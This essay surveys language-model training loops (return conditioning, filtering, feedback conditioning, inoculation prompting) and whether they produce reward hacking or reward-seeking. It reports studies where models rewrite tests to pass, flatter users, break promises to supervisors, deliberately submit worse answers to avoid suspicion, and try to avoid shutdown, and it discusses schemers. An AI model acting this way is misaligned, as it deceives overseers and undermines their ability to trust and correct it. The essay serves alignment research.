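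So a return-conditioned loop can do at least as well as PPO, which the supervised loop failed to do on most of the robot tasks. One likely reason is that GPT-2 already often wrote harmless text, so the loop only had to make it do so more often. The task also has no chance events between the model's words and the finished text.

Quark's penalty runs in the opposite direction from the usual one in RLHF. It measures the divergence of the original model from the new one:

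$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the new one, and y is the next token. Suppose the original model gives some token a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to one half. The usual penalty would be about 6.2 before weighting, while Quark's would be only 0.69. If the probability rose to 99%, Quark's penalty would be 4.6, because the new model would have almost abandoned everything the original used to write. This kind of penalty therefore does little to stop a rare exploit from becoming common, though it does discourage a complete takeover. Lu and colleagues didn't test for exploits.

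### Rewritten instructions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, relabelled the instruction instead of adding a special token. In their loop, the model answers a question under an instruction, and a program checks whether the answer fits the instruction. If it doesn't, the program writes a new instruction that the answer does fit. A wrong answer to "give a correct answer" could become a good example of following "give a wrong answer". The model then trains to predict the answers from the corrected instructions.

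Zhang and colleagues tested relabelling on 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-Large, a small Google model. They report gains of 11.2% over PPO and 32.6% over filtering, which imitates only correct answers. The second comparison seems to favour relabelling over filtering, since both methods learn from a correctness check and only relabelling keeps the incorrect answers.

But the method also has two extra terms in its loss. One rewards varied outputs. The other makes an answer more likely under its own question and instruction than under those of other examples, to stop the model from learning to give the same answer whatever the instruction. This second term pushes some probabilities down, which plain prediction never does directly. The gains come from the whole method, and relabelling may account for only part of them.

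### Written feedback as the command

A newer version replaces the score with a written critique. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that used a critique to get a better answer and then trained on the answer alone. Feedback-conditioned methods instead keep the critique in the prompt during training.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen answered problems, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on the answers. Qwen then learned to predict each answer from the problem and the comment. In the loop that followed, Qwen received each new problem with a favourable comment in front of it. After Qwen answered, GPT-5-nano wrote a new comment, and Qwen trained on its answer with the new comment in place of the one it had been given.

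The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning. GRPO used numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| One round of filtering | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| One round of feedback conditioning | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO alone | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback conditioning, then the loop | 38.7 | 47.8 |

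In mathematics, the loop produced most of the gain, whereas for the Online Decision Transformer most of it came before the loop. Whether the loop matches GRPO depends on the settings. The loop reached 38.7 when the program collected large batches of answers and made four updates on each, but only 35.3 with smaller batches and one update each. Comments in the style of an ordinary user, which were vaguer than a professional reviewer's, lowered that score to 32.8, still well above the untrained model.

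Luo and colleagues present their method as conditional generation rather than reward optimisation. Their own derivation weakens this contrast. If o is an answer to problem x and c⁺ is a favourable comment, the ideal conditioned policy is

$$\pi(o \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\,P(c^+ \mid x, o)$$

where π_ref is the original model. Luo and colleagues show that this policy also maximises

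$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log P(c^+ \mid x, o)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is the log-probability of the favourable comment. Training therefore reinforces an answer that misleads the commenter as much as one that deserves the praise.

The loop amplified conciseness, which Luo and colleagues didn't want. Some of the favourable comments praised an answer for being concise. When the program used these comments as commands, the model gave shorter answers, received more comments about conciseness, and learned to write still shorter ones. Average length kept falling and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues fixed the problem by removing comments about length from the commands. This shows how a return-conditioned loop can push one requested property too far, though it wasn't reward hacking in the usual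 sense.

The conditioned model also followed unfavourable commands. On one mathematics test, it scored 68.5% after a fully positive comment and 17.1% after a fully negative one, far below the untrained model's 63.8%. The 68.5% is close to the model's score before the loop (68.7%) and well below its score afterwards (76.5%), so the comments were probably tested before the loop. If so, the results don't show whether the loop preserved this responsiveness, which the Online Decision Transformer largely lost on the hopper.

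Later in training, GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's answers higher scores than those from Luo and colleagues' method, even though the two methods were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. They may be right, because GRPO trained directly on those scores and could have learned to raise them without improving its answers. But clearer explanations could also have raised the scores without making the final answers more accurate. The comparison doesn't include a count of hacks.

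### Loops that only filter

Many language-model loops have no reward label. STaR, published in 2022, trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer. ReST-EM, from 2024, repeats a cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning a few times. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a round of filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model R1. All three methods are forms of success conditioning, in which the first update after sampling points in the same direction as a REINFORCE update.

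In practice, filtering can still fall well short of a policy gradient. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a small Qwen model on counting problems and compared filtering with GRPO. On 73 problems that the model initially solved only some of the time, the results on new test problems were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| One round of filtering | 66.9% |
| Three rounds of filtering | 70.1% |
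| GRPO | 77.8% |

GRPO used more samples here, but it still led one round of filtering by 8 to 9 points on two other problem sets where both methods used equal numbers of samples. Most of GRPO's gain usually came from hard problems. Filtering supplied few correct answers to these because the model rarely solved them. In one dataset, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from hard problems. GRPO mostly made rare successes more reliable. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model already solved 98% of a sample of problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

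Chaudhry notes that two 2025 studies found that filtered methods performed about as well as GRPO when they sampled from the current model at every iteration. The three-round loop refreshed its samples only three times, while GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times.

Policy gradients can also do worse than filtering. *HexIt* (2026) trained a model, apparently not a language model, to divide three-dimensional shapes into blocks. Imitating its own accepted attempts improved the model, while PPO and GRPO made it worse with the same number of attempts. Even with a limit on how far each round could move the policy, PPO and GRPO lost at least a third of their successes within three rounds. The tests were small and began from a single starting policy.

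### Reward hacking after filtering

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of reward hacking in a filtering loop. The researchers built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which a model could earn a high reward by behaving badly. They used four sets for training, including tasks that rewarded agreeing with the user's opinions. They used the other four for testing, and these rewarded different kinds of bad behaviour, such as choosing code that would score well for the wrong reasons.

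GPT-3.5 Turbo went through 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a program kept the one with the highest reward. The model then trained on 100 of the kept responses from each of four training sets. It could reason in a private scratchpad, which the program ignored when assigning rewards.

On the four test sets, the model hacked 2.6 times as often after training as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 on the code task. In its scratchpads, the model also reasoned more often about the user's beliefs and about how someone would evaluate its answer. So training a model to imitate its own best outputs can produce reward hacking, including on tasks that weren't part of the training.

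Training on the best of five responses can spread a hack quickly. Suppose a model hacks 10% of the time, a hack always scores highest, and the model learns to reproduce the selected responses perfectly each round. At least one of five responses will be a hack 41% of the time, so the model's hack rate rises to 41% after one round and 93% after two. Real fine-tuning on a few hundred examples should be slower.

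The experiment has no reward label, so it is only analogous to return conditioning. It also trained only on hackable prompts, whereas real training sets include other prompts too. The 2.6-fold increase is relative only to an earlier version of the same model. In separate tests, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that fine-tuning or prompting GPT-3.5 with examples of honest behaviour also raised hacking in most settings, perhaps because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, another 2024 study, by Denison and others, used both expert iteration and PPO on exploitable tasks and examined whether simple hacks lead to tampering with the reward itself.

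A filter can also let hacks spread from one model to another. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a program. The model could find the right expression or rewrite the test so that everything passed. They kept about 15,600 solutions that passed, of which 1.2% were hacks. A filter that relied on the test could not remove these hacks, because they passed it.

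They then trained smaller models to imitate the filtered solutions before training them with GRPO. Only two of eight models learned to hack under GRPO without the imitation stage, but several of the others did when it was included. These models almost never hacked at the start of GRPO, yet one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in over 96% of final tests. Llama 3.1-8B hardly hacked even with the imitation stage.

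One round of imitation should roughly copy the 1.2% hacking rate, but repeated filtering would raise it, so these runs don't show that imitation is harmless and that only GRPO causes the hacking. If a hack always passes and an honest attempt passes half the time, each exact round of success conditioning doubles the odds of hacking. A model that starts at 1.2% would then hack more than half the time after seven rounds. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, this would take 42 rounds.

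A single round of training can matter more when the data contain many hacks. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of harmless reward hacking. The models then hacked in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders, and GPT-4.1 also tried to avoid being shut down. The study used no loop and no reward labels, so it shows only what a model might learn once hacks have filled its training data.

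These studies don't show whether imitation in a loop leads to less hacking than a policy gradient that earns the same reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues didn't test PPO, and Chaudhry measured accuracy but not hacking. A fair comparison would train models with both methods on a task with a known exploit and count the hacks at checkpoints with equal reward. Otherwise, filtered models might hack less simply because they earned less reward, which would be a much weaker safety advantage. No such comparison seems to have been published.

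### Honest outputs from a dishonest prompt

Even a perfect filter may not prevent reward hacking. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment on GPT-4o-mini with coding problems whose test cases included a mistake. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case to its code instead of solving the problem properly.

The researchers gave the model a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's request) telling it to pass the tests even if that required special cases. The model hacked 28% of the time. They generated ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks using an automatic judge and manual checks. They deleted the system prompt from the 146 examples that were left and trained the model on them.

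The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, even without the system prompt. In the main control, the researchers trained on honest solutions but left the system prompt in place, and hacking fell. The difference therefore came from changing the prompt between sampling and training.

The reasoning in the examples may explain this result. The final code didn't game the tests, but half of the solutions mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. With the system prompt removed, the model learned to think about the tests without being asked. Commenters suggested training on the code alone to check this, but the post doesn't report that experiment.

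The result also depended on the model. Training other OpenAI models on the same kind of data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every case, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The honest examples seem to reduce hacking while the reasoning in them increases it, and which effect is stronger depends on how often the model hacked before training. The researchers don't think this explains why current frontier models hack.

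This was one round of fine-tuning without a reward label, but hindsight relabelling makes a similar change whenever an output doesn't match its command. In a loop with the labels "hack" and "honest", the program might prompt the model for a hack, and the model might reason about one but write honest code. The program would then store the result under "honest". A user who later asks for honest code may get more reasoning about hacks, and perhaps more hacks.

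In a loop like Quark, the program samples every new text under the top label. Texts that earn this label keep it, so relabelling causes no mismatch for them. The others get lower labels but still contain the reasoning the model produced under the top one. Suppose a request for the top score makes a model think about its grader in half of its outputs, regardless of how well they score. If the model trains only on outputs sampled this way, it will learn to think about the grader half the time under every label. Requesting a modest score would then give less protection than it seems to. This prediction follows from the averaging that Eysenbach and colleagues described, and it still needs to be tested by experiment.

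Some newer methods deliberately remove the command. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a model answers, a judge comments, and the model answers again with the comment in its prompt. Training then teaches the model to produce the improved behaviour without the comment. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also teaches the model to do without the feedback, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, and can add training to predict the feedback. These methods aim to preserve helpful changes, but they could also preserve reasoning about how to please the judge.

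### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Changing the training prompt can also reduce reward hacking. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. When the training data contain a bad behaviour, they add an instruction that asks for it. The model can then learn to produce the behaviour when instructed, rather than by default. They leave the instruction out when the model is used.

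Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen model on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding an answer. They tried adding four different instructions to write code that worked only for the given test. With two of these instructions, the model later wrote more correct solutions than before training. When half of the examples were honest, all four instructions had this effect. Unrelated instructions, such as one about which programming language to avoid, worked much worse.

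The method also reduced learned flattery, toxicity and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that were better at producing the bad behaviour before training usually gave more protection, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. But the method failed with some wordings. On a mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

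This is close to what Zhang and colleagues did when they rewrote instructions to fit wrong answers. It also helps explain why, in the experiment with perfect labels, training on honest solutions without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with it. The system prompt was in effect an inoculation prompt for the second model, and a commenter objected that the comparison was misleading because that model had learned to hack only when told to.

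The trained model can still produce the unwanted behaviour, just as a return-conditioned model can still imitate low-scoring rollouts. A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. Even an instruction to write secure code brought some of it back.

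Wichers and colleagues used only supervised training, but they proposed a version for reinforcement learning. The model would answer an ordinary prompt, and training would then pair the answer with a prompt that asked for the bad behaviour. Researchers call this kind of prompt swap recontextualisation. The proposal reverses the experiment with perfect labels, where the sampling prompt encouraged hacking and the training prompt didn't.

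*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. According to the same paper, Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that part of the benefit may come from training with any fixed prompt, and that later instructions with a similar form can trigger misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite.

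### Labels that describe the grader

A reward label can't distinguish an honest answer from a hack that earns the same score. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to get around this by describing the evaluator in the prompt. During training, the prompt describes how biased or easily fooled the evaluator is. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model trained with. This is related to return conditioning, but the prompt specifies the evaluator instead of the target score.

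In one experiment, Harris and colleagues used PPO to train a Qwen model to check simple sums. If the user's answer was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while agreeing earned s points. Here, s measured how much the evaluator liked agreement and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. At the end, they told the model that s was 0.

With accurate labels, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. The reduction therefore came from the meaning of the labels rather than the extra text. Three of the nine runs with accurate labels failed to learn the distinction and remained sycophantic.

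The test is easier than it may sound, because training already gave more reward for honesty than for agreement whenever s was below 1. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen, that less suggestible evaluators prefer honest answers. It could have learned much less from the labels if every evaluator in training had rewarded the same hack.

In a second experiment, which came closer to that situation, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on political answers that were all biased, with labels for the direction and strength of the bias, and then asked it for an unbiased answer. With labels, 64.8% of responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without them. The original model reached 82.0% when given the same request, so the labels recovered less than half of the even-handedness lost in the biased training.

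## Whether the trained model pursues reward

GPT-3.5 Turbo hacked more often after it had imitated its own best answers, even on tasks outside its training. We can't tell from this result whether it had picked up a set of tricks or had worked out what would earn reward and done that. The same question applies to a return-conditioned model, even one that never hacks, and the command the model receives makes it harder to answer.

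### Three models with the same score

Suppose a loop has produced a model that plays the two-room game perfectly. With a command of 5, it goes red then blue and gets all 5 coins. At least three different models would do this:

- A model with habits goes red in the first room and blue in the second because training made those actions more likely. The command makes no difference.
- A command-follower has learned which doors go with which totals, and opens the ones that match the command.
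- A reward-seeker works out which doors pay the most and opens those.

A loop in which the average return rose steadily could produce any of them, so policy improvement doesn't help us choose between them. Only one of the two LunarLander agents from Srivastava and colleagues followed its commands closely, and testing with high commands alone wouldn't have revealed this.

### What a low command reveals

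With a command of 2, the command-follower goes red-red and gets 2 coins, while the other two models still get 5.

The command-follower needs information about how to get coins even though it isn't pursuing them. To earn exactly 2 coins in an unfamiliar version of the game, it would have to predict how many coins each door gives, so that it could avoid the valuable one in the second room. A reward-seeker needs the same information, so finding it inside a model isn't evidence that the model pursues reward.

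A model can also overshoot a low command for reasons other than pursuing reward. TakeCover, the game about dodging fireballs, gives 1 point for each step the agent survives. Srivastava and colleagues explain that returns below 200 aren't possible, because the monsters appear at random and the game gets harder only gradually. An agent that scores 250 after a command for 100 therefore hasn't shown a preference for points. They also warn that keeping only the best episodes in the buffer may make the agent worse at following low commands, since the network trains on low returns only at the start.

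### How a loop makes the command irrelevant

Training teaches a network to use the command only if the command helps it predict actions. Let A be the pair of doors opened in a stored game and G the game's return. Reading the return can lower the average prediction loss by at most

$$H(A) - H(A \mid G)$$

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the doors without the return, and H(A | G) is the uncertainty that remains once the network knows it.

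The four possible pairs of doors earn 0, 2, 3 and 5 coins, so the return always identifies the pair. If the stored games contain all four pairs equally often, using the return lowers the loss by log 4, or 1.39 per game. If 99% of the games are red-blue and the other three pairs share the remaining 1%, it lowers the loss by 0.07. If every game is red-blue, using the return does not lower the loss, and the loop is ordinary cloning of a high-return policy, even though the network still has an input for the command.

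This probably explains why the Online Decision Transformer largely stopped responding to commands on the hopper. *Online Decision Transformer* reports that exceptionally large commands still affected the return after the loop, but made it slightly lower and more variable.

Habit is the simpler explanation of the change for a robot with one task, since a network that learns a single way of hopping will hop that way under any command. The change therefore doesn't show that the loop turned a command-follower into a reward-seeker. But once the network has changed in this way, testing it with a low command does little to distinguish habit from reward-seeking, because both predict a high return.

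The more obedient LunarLander agents show that forgetting isn't inevitable, but designers who want to preserve the evidence shouldn't count on avoiding it. They could keep some low-return rollouts in the data and check how the model responds to low commands throughout training.

### Turner's argument against reward-seeking

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the best-known argument against expecting trained agents to seek reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would skip the pizza to get the reward.

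Turner doubts that reinforcement learning will generally produce agents that pursue reward. A reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Those might be a habit of walking to the kitchen or a liking for pizza, and neither has to involve the reward signal. So a network trained by a reward-maximising algorithm may not itself try to maximise reward.

A later note limits Turner's essay to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO. The argument should also cover loops that only filter, because they are so close to REINFORCE, but it fits return-conditioned models less well. Turner originally reasoned that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner has since dropped this point for language models, which have read about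 reward before reinforcement learning begins. The point also doesn't apply to return-conditioned models, which receive a reward figure from the first update.

The rest of the argument still applies, because taking a reward number as input doesn't make a model prefer high numbers. Turner's definition even classifies the same command-follower differently depending on the return requested. When asked for a high return, the model would skip the pizza and take the reward, but when asked for a low return, it might do the opposite.

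Turner also points to *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong drive to tamper with reward in that model. It is weaker evidence against milder reward-seeking, in which a model chooses an answer because it expects the grader to score it highly.

### Why training might select for reward-seeking

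Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris addressed this question in 2025 with their behavioural selection model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) describes it as a way to work out which patterns of thought lead to actions that cause training to keep those patterns. One candidate is a "fitness-seeker", which aims at being selected or at something closely tied to it, such as reward. Another is a schemer, which cooperates with training to gain power later. The third is a "kludge", a mix of aims that suit the training tasks, such as hardcoding test answers and flattering users.

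All of these can produce the same behaviour in training, including reward hacking, but they could behave very differently afterwards. A capable reward-seeker might find a way to get reward that nobody had thought of, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives two reasons to expect the first kind. A single goal such as "get reward" applies to every task, so training may reinforce it more often than any one habit. Pursuing such a goal also takes less reasoning than scheming. A schemer must track a long-term plan that makes no difference to its behaviour in training, and the parts of the network that do this might degrade.

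One reader replied that wanting to do well is only a small part of what a model has to learn in order to do well. If it needs the same skills either way, having a single goal doesn't save much learning. This objection seems strong for the hopper, which has one task and one source of reward. It is weaker for a language model scored by thousands of graders, because working out what each grader rewards could replace many separate habits.

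With relabelling, the model could learn to do what goes with the label rather than to get the most reward, a possibility the general argument leaves out. The two rules are equally simple and widely applicable, but only the first correctly predicts the low-return records. Training on varied labels should therefore favour command-following, though most of that advantage is gone in the two-room game with 99% red-blue records. A loop that only filters has no labels, so the model can't learn to follow them.

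*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which could turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems pursue. Reward-seeking models could also differ in which reward they pursue. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026) considers near-future models that pursue reward for its own sake, and tentatively gives a 55% chance that such a model would care only about reward in the current episode. It gives the remaining 45% to models that also care about reward in other episodes, and considers these much more dangerous because they have a reason to cooperate across copies and hide what they are doing.

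### Evidence from language models

The most direct test so far changes what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy got the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

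$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model uses style f when it believes that the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers the alternative. The second is how often it uses f when it believes these preferences are swapped. A positive difference means the model tends to follow G's preference over D's. A fixed habit would give a difference near zero, because it wouldn't depend on these beliefs.

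The two parties' preferences need to conflict. In early experiments that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model could have followed the grader's preference to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew during training, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some longer tasks.

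In one of the honesty tests, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the work. This table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often in the first condition as it had before reading any documents. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

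Habits alone can't easily explain these results. But the checkpoints come from one training run, before o3's safety training. The measurement also doesn't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else.

For models that developers have released, the evidence is more mixed. On short programming problems, the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 favoured it by 2. After Redwood Research used reinforcement learning to train both models to hack coding tests, the figures rose to 86 and 15. We would expect this if learning to hack made the models more responsive to graders in general, since the documents never mentioned the hacks the models had learned.

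Other evidence comes from what models write and from their internal activity. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as this kind of reinforcement learning continued. Højmark and colleagues also describe a version of Claude Mythos that gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading.

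A model can be aware of a grader without wanting its approval, just as a conscientious student can think about what the examiner will check. The result for Claude Fable 5 is more informative because Anthropic intervened on the model. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping it earn reward. The result doesn't show whether the model was pursuing reward or using information about the grader to understand its task.

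Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that worked with OpenAI on the belief experiments, reported in October 2026 that another model, GLM-5.3, sometimes reasons about how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour. A model would need to reason like this to seek reward in order to protect its other goals.

These models learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to have run the belief experiments on a model from a return-conditioned loop. The results suggest that language models trained under many graders could realistically come to seek reward, but we can't infer from them how often relabelling would produce this.

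### Tests that would separate the explanations

The two-room game can show what such experiments would need to vary. Suppose the organisers swap the payouts in the first room, so that blue now pays 2 coins and red pays nothing, and post a sign explaining the change. With a command of 5, a command-follower that understands the sign and a reward-seeker would both go blue-blue. With a command of 2, the three explanations predict different routes. A model repeating its old habit would go red-blue, which now earns 3 coins. The command-follower would go blue-red for 2, and the reward-seeker would go blue-blue for 5.

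The table also includes two other tests. In one, the model is offered an exploit that never appeared in training, a new door that pays 50 coins. In the other, an experimenter looks for the model's internal estimate of what the blue door in the second room pays and raises it from 3 to 50.

| Test | Habits | Command-following | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, command of 2 | 5 coins | 2 coins | 5 coins |
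| Swapped payouts, command of 5 | 3 coins | 5 coins | 5 coins |
| Swapped payouts, command of 2 | 3 coins | 2 coins | 5 coins |
| New door, command of 5 | Ignores the door | Ignores the door | Uses the door |
| New door, command of 50 | Ignores the door | Uses the door | Uses the door |
| Raised estimate, command of 3 | No change | Avoids blue | Favours blue |

A command-follower and a reward-seeker could both use an internal estimate of reward to choose actions, so finding an estimate that affects the model's actions isn't enough to tell which one the model is. As the last row shows, raising the estimate above the command should shift their actions in opposite directions.

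These predictions assume that the model has learned what changed. After the swap, a command-follower that had only memorised which doors go with which numbers might still respond to a command of 2 by going red-red, and get no reward. It might also have no separate estimate of how much reward each door gives, so the internal test would have nothing to change. Failing to use the new door would also be weak evidence, unless the researchers had checked that the model had learned how much reward that door gives.

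The experiment with invented documents would need a similar adjustment for a return-conditioned language model. If the model is commanded to get the top score, a command-follower will do whatever it believes the grader likes, so it will look like a reward-seeker in the results. Researchers could repeat the test with a command to get a low score. A command-follower should then do what it believes the grader dislikes and produce a negative result, while a reward-seeker's result should stay positive.

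A capable reward-seeker might recognise these tests and obey a low command because it expects the testers to reward obedience. Højmark and colleagues found that some models, when told of a conflict between a grader and a user, recognised it as a test and sided with the user for that reason. This is partly why they changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning instead of describing the grader in the prompt. They aren't sure the method will keep working, since more capable models might notice that their beliefs have been altered.

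Redwood Research discusses a different approach, the "honest test". Developers give a model real control over its own training in an isolated environment, truthfully tell it that it has this control, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should do so even if it expects the developers to stop using it afterwards, whereas a model that wants to remain in use has a reason to refuse.

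The model also has to believe the offer, and developers who train against bad results may just teach it to stop believing them. If the model is return-conditioned, the developers should also make the offer while commanding a low return. A model that only follows commands might set its reward to the maximum after a command for the highest possible reward, because it had in effect been asked to.
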